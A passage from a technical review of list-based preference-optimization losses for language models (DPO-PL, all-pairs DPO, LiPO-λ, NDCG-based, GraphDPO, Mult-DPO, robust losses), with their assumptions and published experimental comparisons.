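A third option reveals the strength. Let one half give A, B and C rewards of $z$, 0 and $-z$, and the other half the reverse. Everyone picks B with probability

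$$\frac{1}{e^{z}+1+e^{-z}},$$

which is 33% if people are indifferent, 29% if $z=\log 2$ and 9% if $z=\log 10$. All three pairs stay at 50% throughout.

The general result, Theorem 4.2, restates a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues. Under this theorem, choices from three or more options identify the whole distribution of tastes if the distribution does not have extremely heavy tails, the features vary freely over a region around zero, and the responses a rater sees do not depend on that rater's tastes.

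This result is compatible with the finding that even full rankings of three cannot identify two groups, because the two rest on different assumptions. The mixture theorems allow each group to give each response any weight, so knowing one response's weight doesn't help infer another's. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a reward that is linear in the responses' features. This links all the responses, so a continuous range of different lists provides evidence about the same tastes. They leave nonlinear rewards as an open question, and a language model's implicit reward is not linear in any known set of features.

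Another experiment used simulated users who chose phrases that suited their personality. Two of the three personality types were exact opposites. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The researchers then trained a mixture of DPO models and measured how often the best model for each type agreed with that type's preferences.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
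|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Mixture, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One ordinary DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices from three helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but did slightly worse on the third type, where a single DPO model beat both mixtures. The gains are modest compared with those that would come from knowing the types. Some of the improvement could also come from having more data, since a choice from three contains two comparisons rather than one.

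### Linking pairs to the same rater

If a dataset records who made each judgment, a developer can also put together rankings without longer lists, by combining the answers of anyone who judged all three pairs among A, B and C. Even a few answers linked to the same rater are useful.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous answers to one pair cannot separate lasting disagreement from noise. If 70% of answers favor A, everyone might pick A 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always pick A. Two different raters disagree 42% of the time in both cases. The simplest way to tell the cases apart is to ask the same rater twice, because their two answers would differ 42% of the time in the first case and never in the second. The disagreement rate between raters minus the rate within raters measures the lasting disagreement.

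One full ranking per rater does not by itself show whether a split population consists of two firm camps or of people who each choose at random between the same two orders. A Plackett-Luce mixture rules out the second explanation by assumption. Asking each rater the same question twice tests it directly, provided that raters don't remember their first answer and repeat it. Saravanan and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once a rater's type is fixed, and they tested their method only on synthetic data. Repeated questions also can't show how many raters had no preference but were forced to choose. Measuring that requires letting raters abstain.

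Pairs from different prompts can also help, but Chidambaram and colleagues show that to recover a rater's complete preferences, the number of sufficiently varied pairs from that rater must grow with the number of parameters in the reward model. They consider this unrealistic for rich models. Their lemma also assumes the probability of each choice is known, while a single answer shows only which response the rater chose that time.

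Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous pairs. With two judgments from each rater, however, they can estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across people and use that estimate to correct the DPO loss. The correction is approximate and requires training an extra model to predict a rater's two judgments jointly.

Shirali and colleagues construct a DPO-like loss that learns the correct average reward when every type of user labels every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. It works because the odds that all types prefer A, rather than all preferring B, are the product of each type's odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the types' reward gaps. In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who cared only about length, agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4%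 under ordinary DPO to 71.7% under this loss.

Throwing away every disagreement is wasteful, but they prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reaches the right answer must do so. To avoid this, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabeling the data with the average. Ordinary pairwise DPO can then train on the new labels, since they all come from a single reward.

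## Where does DPO-PL fall short, and what do other list-based losses change?

DPO-PL needs a complete, strict and correct ranking of responses that differ from one another. Many lists don't meet these conditions, because a judge may tie several responses, rank some wrongly or see two that are almost identical. If the judge gives scores, DPO-PL uses only their order. Other list-based losses each deal with some of these problems, and ordinary pairs already deal with a few.

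### Score gaps

DPO-PL ignores the gaps between scores, so it treats 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Liu, Qin and colleagues designed LiPO-λ, the method they recommend in *LiPO*, to use these gaps. It starts from the all-pairs DPO loss and multiplies each pair by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LiPO-}\lambda}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)\right],$$

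$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+t_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+t_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the judge's score for response $i$, between 0 and 1, and $t_i$ is the response's position when we sort the list by the model's current implicit rewards. The first factor, the difference in gain, grows with the gap between the judge's scores. The second, the difference in rank discount, is larger near the top of the model's list than near the bottom.

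The weights come from web search, where researchers measure a ranking by its discounted cumulative gain (DCG). DCG is the sum of the items' gains, each divided by the logarithm of one plus the item's position. $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much DCG would change if responses $i$ and $j$ swapped places. The table gives the weights for the two lists when the model has the order right. The logarithms are base 2, but another base would only rescale the weights.

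| Pair | Scores 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Scores 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Top and middle | 0.211 | 0.0036 |
| Top and bottom | 0.490 | 0.0098 |
| Middle and bottom | 0.053 | 0.0013 |

The top-bottom pair counts about 50 times as much in the first list as in the second. Near-ties are also the pairs a judge is most likely to get wrong, so giving them little weight should reduce the effect of scoring errors. LLM-jp-4's developers used a cruder version of this idea, dropping pairs with a gap below 2 and treating the rest alike.

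The rank discount corrects a different feature of DPO-PL. In a list of four responses with equal rewards, DPO-PL pushes the third and fourth apart three times as hard as the first and second, which is odd for a model that should produce the best response. LiPO-λ's discount weights a swap of the first two positions about five times as heavily as a swap of the last two, if the score gaps are equal.

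This discount makes LiPO-λ list-based, even though its formula is a sum over pairs. Suppose the model ranks A first and C second, and B's reward then rises above C's. C drops to third place, and the discount factor for A and C rises from 0.37 to 0.50, although neither of their rewards has changed. DPO-PL fixes the positions according to the judge's ranking, but LiPO-λ updates them as the model learns. Liu, Qin and colleagues cite earlier research on search in which this made training smoother. Every implicit reward is zero before the first update, so the first weights depend on how the code breaks the tie.

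The gain factor, however, depends only on the two scores in the pair. A developer could keep it, drop the discount and train on a plain sum over pairs, so wanting to use score gaps is not a reason to prefer lists to pairs.

LiPO-λ also makes limited use of the score gaps. They affect how much a pair counts, but they don't set a target for the difference in rewards. The loss on a pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 keeps falling as the rewards move apart, though more slowly than it would with a larger score gap. The squared-error loss that Liu, Qin and colleagues include in their comparison does set a target, so it would stop pushing these rewards apart at a gap of 0.02.

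When a dataset has only ranks, the scores LiPO-λ needs must be made up. For OpenAssistant's lists of three, Liu, Qin and colleagues scored each response by its share of wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, which gives 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. The top-bottom pair therefore gets a larger gain factor than the others. This breaks the earlier rule that a response's pairs with lower-ranked responses must all have equal weights. Suppose rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model with weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. The gain factors raise the odds of A beating C from 4:1 to about 4.7:1. Best-versus-worst pairs have a more severe form of the same fault.

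### Training on NDCG directly

LiPO-λ uses DCG only to set its weights. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* makes the metric itself the training objective. An earlier version by Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, explains how. (They class LiPO-λ as pairwise because its formula is a sum over pairs, so the labels "pairwise" and "listwise" vary between papers.)

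The metric is NDCG, which is DCG divided by the highest DCG that any order of the list could give. A perfect order scores 1. Reversing the list with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 lowers NDCG to 0.61, while reversing the list with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 lowers it only to 0.99. NDCG therefore takes score gaps into account, but it doesn't work directly as a training loss. The model's rewards affect NDCG only through their order, so a small change in a reward usually leaves it unchanged. The gradient is then zero, so the model learns nothing.

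Zhao and colleagues solve this with soft sorting, which gives each response a share of every position instead of a single rank. The shares for position $i$ are

$$\text{softmax}\left[\frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j-\sum_{k}|s_j-s_k|}{T}\right],$$

where the softmax runs over the responses $j$. The temperature $T$ controls how sharp the shares are. For the first position, the multiplier on $s_j$ is positive, so high rewards get the largest share. For the last position it is negative, and low rewards do. In the middle of an odd-length list it is zero, which leaves only the total distance to the other rewards and favors the response in the middle. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1 and $T=1$, the shares are as follows.

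| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Second | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Third | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Total | 93% | 114% | 93% |

The shares of each position add up to 100%, but the shares held by each response don't. B's shares total 114%, so its gain would count too much. Zhao and colleagues fix this with Sinkhorn scaling, which rescales the columns and rows in turn until each one adds up to 100%. A then has 68% of first place, B 28% and C 4%. Removing this step harmed the trained models more than the other changes they tried.

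The final step gives each position the average gain of the responses that share it and calculates NDCG from these averages. With the same weights of 4, 2 and 1, the result is 0.925 for the list with large score gaps and 0.998 for the list with small ones. The true NDCG is 1 for both because the order is already right. Training would therefore keep separating the responses in the first list and nearly stop in the second.

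A lower temperature brings the approximation closer to true NDCG. At $T=0.1$, A's share of first place is 99.9% before scaling. But Zhao and colleagues found that closer approximations tended to produce worse models, and they settled on $T=1$. They suggest two reasons, which they didn't test separately. A closer approximation has more flat stretches where the gradient is zero, as in NDCG itself, and it may also force good responses with similar scores into a strict order, making some of them less probable.

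The flat stretches are a particular problem when the model confidently has the order backwards, because a low temperature then leaves almost no gradient to correct it. DPO-PL, by contrast, produces a large gradient on such a list.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a second approximation, which replaces each response's rank with

$$1+\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma\big(\alpha(s_i-s_j)\big).$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is the expected rank under the Bradley-Terry model. They used $\alpha=25$, which gives ranks much closer to whole numbers for the same rewards. They suggest this version may also have suffered from vanishing gradients.

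### Ties and partial orders

DPO-PL cannot represent a tie. If two of four sampled answers to a math problem are correct and two are wrong, four strict rankings fit the facts, and a developer has to choose one arbitrarily. In a list of eight with three correct answers, 720 rankings fit. This problem comes from fitting a whole ranking, since all-pairs DPO can leave out the tied pairs, as LiPO-λ does.

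Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, propose GraphDPO, which represents the judgments as a graph with an arrow from each response to every response that is worse. Tied responses have no arrow between them. Each response with something below it contributes the term

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\text{ worse than }i}e^{s_j}},$$

and the loss is the average of these terms. A response therefore competes only with those that are strictly worse. In a strict ranking these are all the responses below it, so GraphDPO gives the DPO-PL loss divided by K − 1. With two responses it is ordinary DPO. When there are ties it is generally only an approximation to Plackett-Luce, as Liu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

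*Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) starts from recommender systems, where a user may have liked several films and ignored many others. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the exact probability of this outcome is the sum of the probabilities of every ranking that puts the liked films first. Ten liked films can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. A rearranged formula reduces the sum to about a thousand terms, but that number still doubles with each additional liked film.

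Mult-DPO replaces this sum with a simpler event. Imagine drawing $k$ times from the whole list with probability proportional to weight, putting each item back afterwards. The loss uses the probability of drawing each of the $k$ preferred items exactly once:

$$k!\prod_{i\text{ preferred}}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_j}}.$$

Each preferred item is therefore compared with the entire list, including the other preferred items. This probability is never higher than the exact one, because the Plackett-Luce model removes each item after it is picked, so later picks are made from fewer items. The two probabilities are equal when there is only one preferred item. Zhu, Steck and colleagues also give a version for several levels of preference, such as star ratings. This version becomes the full Plackett-Luce model when every level contains a single item.

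The differences are easiest to see in the pushes on individual responses. Suppose A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, and the model currently gives A a weight of 4 and the other three a weight of 1 each. The table shows the pushes before any averaging.

| Loss | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PL with the order A, B, C, D | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
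| Exact Plackett-Luce sum over all four orders | 0.21 | 0.63 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| GraphDPO | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Mult-DPO | −0.14 | 0.71 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| All pairs of one correct and one wrong | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

DPO-PL puts nearly all the downward push on D and slightly raises C, although both are wrong. The other losses treat C and D alike. But Mult-DPO pushes A down even though it is correct, because A has 4/7 of the total weight and the loss is lowest when the two preferred responses have half each. Mult-DPO therefore favors equal rewards for the preferred responses, although nothing in the data requires this. This could be useful if a developer wants variety among the correct answers.

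Zhu, Steck and colleagues also prove a limit on how far Mult-DPO's loss can exceed the exact one. If $W_+$ is the total weight of the preferred items and $W_-$ the total weight of the rest, the difference is at most

$$(k-1)\log\left(1+\frac{W_+}{W_-}\right).$$

The limit is tightest when the rejected items have most of the weight, and it loosens as training succeeds. Zhu, Steck and colleagues therefore suggest choosing rejected items that the model still rates highly.

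The right loss depends on what a tie means. If two answers are tied because both are correct, there is no hidden order to recover, and leaving the pair out is reasonable. If the judge had a strict order but reported only groups, the exact Plackett-Luce sum is the right probability and GraphDPO gives biased estimates. For example, if each judge names only the worst of three responses, training with GraphDPO is identical to training on the two available pairs and has the same bias.

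Partial orders raise a further difficulty because two responses may be incomparable without being equally good. In experiments on programming problems, Liu, Sun and colleagues grouped programs by the share of tests they passed. Two programs that passed different tests at the same rate went into the same group, with no arrow between them. This grouping works as long as the responses fall into ordered levels, but if A beats C and B is comparable with neither, any level for B would imply at least one comparison that nobody made. GraphDPO's formula still applies to such a graph, and the arrows could also have fractional weights for uncertain comparisons, but Liu, Sun and colleagues tested neither.

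### Unreliable rankings

DPO-PL treats every ranking as valid, even when a judge made a mistake. Wu and colleagues modify the loss to allow for unreliable rankings. They consider every probability distribution that gives the observed ranking a probability of at least $1-\rho$, and they minimize the expected loss under the distribution that makes it highest.

This sounds expensive, since a list of eight has 40,320 rankings. But the worst distribution simply puts the spare probability $\rho$ on the ranking with the highest loss, so

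$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\mathcal{L}(\text{worst ranking}).$$

The worst ranking is the reverse of the model's own order, so it can be found just by sorting the responses. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for responses A, B and C, the DPO-PL loss is 0.97 for the observed order A, B, C and 3.04 for the reversed order. With $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss is 1.07.

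Widening the reward gap on a single observed preference always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. With two responses, the robust loss is lowest when the model gives that preference a probability of $1-\rho$. For $\rho=0.05$, the minimum is at a reward gap of $\log 19$, or 2.94, and the loss rises beyond it. Once the model agrees with the judge, the robust loss is the same as label smoothing, a standard way to prevent overconfidence in classifiers, and pairwise DPO can use it too.

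The robust loss does not identify mistaken rankings or give them less weight. Suppose the judge ranks the responses C, B, A while the model still gives A, B and C weights of 4, 2 and 1. That ranking already has the highest possible loss, so the loss is 3.04 for any $\rho$. A ranking that completely contradicts the model therefore keeps its full influence, while one that agrees with the model has less. The method limits the damage from errors by making the model less certain overall. It also uses the same $\rho$ for every list, although a judge is more likely to confuse two near-equal responses than a good one and a bad one.

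Wu and colleagues' guarantees are about how easily training can minimize this loss. If the lists are fixed and the model's log-probabilities are linear in known features (up to a normalizing constant), the loss is convex, and the number of examples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the model generates its own lists during training, the loss is no longer convex, and training is guaranteed only to approach a point where further small steps bring no improvement. That point may not be the best one. Neither result shows that the trained model recovers the true ranking from faulty labels.

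The results are sensitive to the choice of $\rho$. Wu and colleagues corrupted rankings from *UltraFeedback*, either by swapping the two neighbors with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. Models trained with $\rho=0.05$ agreed with the clean rankings better than plain DPO-PL models did in all eight corrupted conditions they report. Models trained with $\rho=0.10$ did worse than plain DPO-PL models in nine of ten conditions, which include two with clean labels.

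### Near-duplicates

When a developer samples several responses from one model, some may differ by only a word or two. Suppose A and B are equally good, so each ranks first with probability 1/2. If we add a copy of B, the Plackett-Luce model gives all three responses the same weight, and A's probability falls to 1/3. A sensible judge would still choose A half the time and split the other half between the two copies of B.

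The cause is Luce's assumption that a response keeps the same weight whatever else is in the list. This assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *RLHF and IIA* (2023) illustrates the problem with the one-word messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" to the options should take choices from "cat" but not from "dog". The paper argues that the models behind current preference training all rely on IIA, and that this can reward a language model for producing undesirable text.

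The Bradley-Terry model makes the same assumption, but the assumption matters less for pairs. Suppose half the judges rank A above both copies of B, half rank A below both, and all of them order the two copies at random. The table shows the weight each method would learn for A if each copy has a weight of 1.

| Method | A's weight |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 |
| Full ranking (DPO-PL) | 0.78 |
| GraphDPO, with the copies tied | 1.41 |
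| Mult-DPO, with the copies tied | 1 |
| Best-versus-rest | 2 |

All-pairs DPO correctly rates A as highly as B, since A beats each copy half the time. DPO-PL underrates A just because B has a copy. A low $\beta$ also magnifies this error. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that produces only these three responses, with equal probability, the trained model would produce A only 4% of the time. Treating the copies as tied doesn't reliably help, because GraphDPO then overrates A.

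No set of weights can describe these judges completely, because A needs a weight of 1 to match the head-to-head results and a weight of 2 to match the first places. Removing near-duplicates before ranking avoids the conflict, though someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

Mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, which Li and colleagues used to represent groups of raters, relax IIA for the population as a whole. Suppose half the raters give A, B and a copy of B weights of 100, 1 and 1, and the other half give them weights of 1, 100 and 100. Adding the copy then lowers A's chance of coming first only from 50% to 49%. Each group still obeys IIA, so the mixture works here because B and its copy appeal to the same people. It would not help within a group whose members are all undecided between A and B.

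### One response or group against the rest

Some losses use the whole list at once but only part of its order. The simplest is S-DPO, which Zhu, Steck and colleagues describe as Mult-DPO with one preferred response. It uses only the first stage of DPO-PL, which compares the preferred response with all the others together, so the order of the others doesn't affect the loss.

Unlike best-versus-rest pairs, S-DPO doesn't treat the best response's wins over the others as independent. But both methods use only the information about which response is best, so they have the same low efficiency when the responses have equal rewards.

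*Multi-Preference Optimization* compares a preferred group of responses with a rejected one. This kind of split drops the order within each group. If four of eight responses are in each group, 576 different rankings give the same split. Identifying the split takes only 6.1 of the 15.3 bits needed to identify the full ranking. Nothing is lost if the judge only marked answers as right or wrong, but a developer who starts with a ranking or detailed scores discards most of that information.

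The softmax loss that Liu, Qin and colleagues take from ListNet can keep more of the information in the judge's scores. It divides each score by their total and trains the softmax of the model's rewards to match the resulting shares. Scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 become 66%, 33.3% and 0.7%, while scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 become 34%, 33.3% and 32.7%. This gives every reward gap a definite target, which LiPO-λ and DPO-PL do not.

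However, the targets depend on ratios of scores instead of differences. In the first list, the two gaps between neighboring scores are both 0.49, but the target reward gaps are 0.68 between the top and middle responses and 3.91 between the middle and bottom ones. Adding 1 to every score would shrink these targets to 0.28 and 0.40. Liu, Qin and colleagues consider this loss better suited to data such as clicks, where most items score zero. If only one item has a positive score, the softmax loss is the same as S-DPO and ignores the order of the other items.

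## Do list-based losses train better models than DPO?

Switching from best-versus-worst pairs to DPO-PL trains the model on more responses per prompt and also replaces the pairwise loss with a list-based one, so either change could explain an improvement. All-pairs DPO separates the two effects because it uses the same responses as DPO-PL and the same loss as ordinary DPO. It can be compared with best-versus-worst training to measure how much the discarded pairs help, and with DPO-PL to measure how much ignoring the dependence between pairs hurts performance.

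*LiPO* and *Ordinal Preference Optimization* both test DPO-PL and all-pairs DPO on the same lists and find almost no difference between the two losses. Using more responses seems to help much more than the choice between these losses. Neither paper provides evidence about hidden disagreement between raters, because each list has only one set of scores or one ranking.

### DPO-PL and all-pairs DPO on the same lists

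Liu, Qin and colleagues trained T5-large, a 770-million-parameter language model, to summarize Reddit posts and to act as a helpful assistant in Anthropic's dialogues. After supervised fine-tuning, they sampled eight responses to each prompt from the model and scored them with an 11-billion-parameter reward model. They then trained the model separately with each loss on the same lists, using $\beta = 0.05$.

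Two judges compared each trained model's responses with those in the fine-tuning data. One was the reward model that had scored the lists, and the other was PaLM 2, a Google model that was not used in the training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won.

| Loss | Reddit, reward model | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
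| All-pairs DPO | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| DPO-PL | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

The 95% confidence intervals range from ±0.6 to ±1.2 points, so DPO-PL and all-pairs DPO are indistinguishable in the first three columns. In the fourth, all-pairs DPO leads by 1.55 points, which is barely more than chance would explain. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

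On the dialogues, all three trained models beat the original responses more than 90% of the time when the reward model was the judge, but lost to them more often than not when PaLM 2 was the judge. PaLM 2's judgments are more trustworthy, because training against a reward model's scores tends to exploit its mistakes, and this one agreed with only 70% of human preferences on held-out dialogues. Liu, Qin and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the best checkpoint from each run.

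They suggest that DPO-PL failed to win because it enforces the order of the whole list and ignores the scores. But all-pairs DPO ignores the scores too, so this can't explain why DPO-PL did no better. They add that the pairwise format may be "less prone to ill-behaved listwise behaviors", but don't say what these are. A simpler explanation is that DPO-PL had little to gain, because a reward model's rankings don't vary at random.

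The result was the same with a larger model, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. DPO-PL and all-pairs DPO were within half a point of each other on both tasks, whichever model judged them. Human raters also showed no clear preference between them. Three raters compared each set of responses, scored each response from 1 to 5 and chose the best. The table shows how often each method's response was the majority choice, with its average score in brackets.

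| Model and task | All-pairs DPO | DPO-PL | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, Reddit | 19% (3.63) | 16% (3.67) | 40% (3.80) |
| T5-large, dialogue | 20% (3.66) | 20% (3.66) | 27% (3.72) |
| T5-XXL, Reddit | 25% (3.86) | 19% (3.81) | 27% (3.90) |

In these tests a reward model had ranked the responses. To test human rankings, Liu, Qin and colleagues used OpenAssistant, with about 2,600 training prompts and three ranked replies to each. With PaLM 2 as the judge, all-pairs DPO had a win rate of 25.48%, DPO-PL 23.54% and LiPO-λ 27.10%. With only 155 test prompts, DPO-PL trailed all-pairs DPO by about three prompts, and LiPO-λ led it by two or three. DPO-PL could have an advantage here because people's rankings vary, but in theory it saves only about 4% of the data for lists of three, which is too little for a test of this size to detect.

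Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two open models, Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B. For each prompt, they collected four responses from *UltraFeedback* and five from a fine-tuned Llama model, then scored all nine with a reward model called ArmoRM. They kept the two best, the two worst and four others. After training, they used four tests to measure how often each model beat its own fine-tuned starting point. ArmoRM judged one test, a pair-preference model from ArmoRM's developers judged another, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the other two, AlpacaEval (805 prompts) and MT-Bench (80 questions). The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

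| Loss | Pair-preference model | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-worst DPO | 71.90 | 70.66 | 74.75 | 52.19 | 67.38 |
| Best-versus-rest DPO | 84.43 | 82.37 | 86.69 | 63.44 | 79.23 |
| All-pairs DPO | 85.34 | 83.31 | 82.79 | 61.56 | 78.25 |
| All pairs, hinge loss | 84.12 | 83.46 | 83.27 | 66.25 | 79.28 |
| DPO-PL | 83.79 | 83.61 | 83.46 | 66.56 | 79.35 |
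| LiPO-λ | 85.11 | 82.52 | 86.13 | 69.06 | 80.71 |
| NDCG loss | 84.98 | 83.05 | 87.54 | 67.81 | 80.85 |

DPO-PL beats all-pairs DPO by 1.1 points on average, but this lead comes entirely from MT-Bench, where the five-point difference amounts to four questions. On the other three tests DPO-PL is 0.2 points behind. The hinge loss in the fourth row, which stops pushing two responses apart once the better one leads by a set margin, is also purely pairwise, and it does as well as DPO-PL. So even if the 1.1 points are real, they don't show that a model has to fit the whole ranking.

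The next table shows the differences between DPO-PL and all-pairs DPO in percentage points. Positive numbers favor DPO-PL. For the last two rows, the other judges are, in order, the pair-preference model, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

| Model and task | List size | Judge that scored the training data | Other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, Reddit | 8 | −0.25 | +0.04 |
| T5-large, dialogue | 8 | −0.50 | −1.55 |
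| T5-XXL, Reddit | 8 | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| T5-XXL, dialogue | 8 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| T5-large, OpenAssistant | 3 | None (human rankings) | −1.94 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, general chat | 8 | −0.78 | −0.79, −0.18, 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, general chat | 8 | +0.30 | −1.55, +0.67, +5.00 |

All-pairs DPO does better in 11 of the 17 comparisons and DPO-PL does better in five. All the differences except the one on MT-Bench are smaller than two points.

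Zhao and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of how much of this is noise. DPO-PL and all-pairs DPO are the same loss for lists of two, but they trained Qwen2-0.5B under both names, and the win rates differed by between 0.1 and 0.6 points. For lists of four, six and eight, the difference averages 0.2 points in favor of all-pairs DPO, across two values of $\beta$ and two judges. DPO-PL may have had a slight technical handicap because its loss is not averaged over the list, which Zhao and colleagues report causes scaling errors in low-precision arithmetic.

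These experiments show that any advantage of DPO-PL is small, but not that it is zero. In theory, all-pairs DPO needs about 14% more rankings than DPO-PL to reach the same precision with lists of eight. On Qwen2-0.5B, doubling the list from four responses to eight raised all-pairs DPO's win rate by only about half a point, so the effect of 14% more data would be too small to detect.

### More responses per prompt

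Discarding pairs appears to matter much more than the choice of loss. On Mistral-7B, all-pairs DPO averaged 78.25% and best-versus-worst DPO only 67.38%. This 11-point gap is about ten times the 1.1-point gap between all-pairs DPO and DPO-PL, but its size depends heavily on $\beta$. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for best-versus-worst DPO and 0.05 for everything else because those values worked best. The table compares the methods at equal $\beta$ by their average score on the three tests other than MT-Bench.

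| β | Best-versus-worst | Best-versus-rest | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| 0.05 | 66.9 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| 0.01 | 72.4 | 80.7 | 76.4 |

All-pairs DPO leads best-versus-worst DPO by 17 points at $\beta = 0.05$ but by only four at $\beta = 0.01$. Best-versus-worst training kept improving as $\beta$ fell to 0.01, the lowest value in the search, so a lower value might have narrowed the gap between the methods' best results.

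In the Plackett-Luce calculations, a higher $\beta$ suits best-versus-worst pairs only because of random upsets, which ArmoRM's fixed scores don't produce. Best-versus-worst DPO probably did better with a low $\beta$ because it had less training. It made one pass over the prompts with two responses each, while the other methods used eight, and a low $\beta$ lets a model move further from its reference in the same number of steps.

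On the same 16 graphics processors, best-versus-worst DPO took about three and a half hours and all-pairs DPO took over twelve and a half. DPO-PL took 12 hours and 26 minutes, which confirms that it saves almost no time over an efficient all-pairs implementation. With a fixed amount of computing time, a developer could train on two responses for each of four times as many prompts, instead of eight responses for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their results show that if a list already exists and computing power is plentiful, training on the whole list is better than training on two responses.

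Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra responses. Zhao and colleagues varied the list size on Qwen2-0.5B, always keeping the best and worst responses and adding others at random. Their win rates come from the pair-preference model with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | 2 responses | 4 responses | 6 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs DPO | 60.75 | 63.26 | 63.03 | 63.82 |
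| DPO-PL | 60.14 | 63.57 | 62.78 | 63.03 |
| LiPO-λ | 60.85 | 61.10 | 62.09 | 62.30 |
| NDCG loss | 61.94 | 62.91 | 64.02 | 64.25 |

All-pairs DPO and DPO-PL gain about three points as the list grows from two responses to four, and very little after that. The two losses that use score gaps keep improving up to eight responses. Liu, Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern on Reddit summaries, where most methods benefited from having more than two responses but only LiPO-λ improved reliably as the lists grew. This may be because longer lists contain more pairs with nearly equal scores. DPO and DPO-PL give the order of such a pair as much weight as any other, while the score-based losses give it very little.

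The Mistral-7B results also suggest that DPO doesn't need every pair. Best-versus-rest DPO averaged 79.23%, a point more than all-pairs DPO, although it never treats the second-best response as a winner. Zhao and colleagues conclude that varied rejected responses matter more than varied preferred ones. In theory, best-versus-rest is a very inefficient way to estimate the rewards of eight similar responses. But a language model has to produce good responses rather than rank bad ones, so knowing which response is best may be most of what it needs. On Qwen2-0.5B, however, the pair-preference model scored best-versus-rest at 60.32%, slightly below best-versus-worst and 3.5 points below all pairs.

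### Losses that use score gaps

The most promising list-based losses also use the scores. In *LiPO*, LiPO-λ beat all-pairs DPO in every comparison. When PaLM 2 judged the outputs, LiPO-λ led by 1.2 points for summaries and 3.1 for dialogue with T5-large, and by 1.4 and 1.0 with T5-XXL. Human raters chose its T5-large summaries more than twice as often as those from all-pairs DPO. With T5-XXL, they chose LiPO-λ's summaries 27% of the time and DPO's 25%, so the advantage may fade as models improve.

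LiPO-λ weights each pair of responses by the gap between their scores and by their positions in the list. Only the position factor makes it list-based, so its success alone doesn't show that lists are better than pairs. Liu, Qin and colleagues tested the two factors by holding each constant in turn. The full weights worked best on both datasets, which suggests that positions improve training beyond what the score gaps contribute.

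A loss that uses the scores can still do worse than DPO. Models trained with the softmax loss, which fits each response's share of the total score, won 75% of Reddit comparisons and 73% of dialogue comparisons according to the reward model, about 13 and 18 percentage points below all-pairs DPO. Liu, Qin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of zero scores in a list of plausible responses.

The squared-error loss did even worse, at 49% and 58%. It gives each response's implicit reward an absolute target equal to the response's score. When $\beta$ is 0.05, a response must become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as it was under the reference model to reach a reward of 0.5. Since no score is below zero, the loss never pushes a response's probability below its value under the reference model, however bad the response is. A different scale for the scores might have produced a fairer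 test.

Zhao and colleagues independently tested LiPO-λ, with mixed results. On Mistral-7B, it averaged 2.5 points more than all-pairs DPO, but it led only on the two GPT-4 tests and was slightly behind according to the other judges. On Qwen2-0.5B, it trailed by 1.5 points with both the pair-preference model and ArmoRM.

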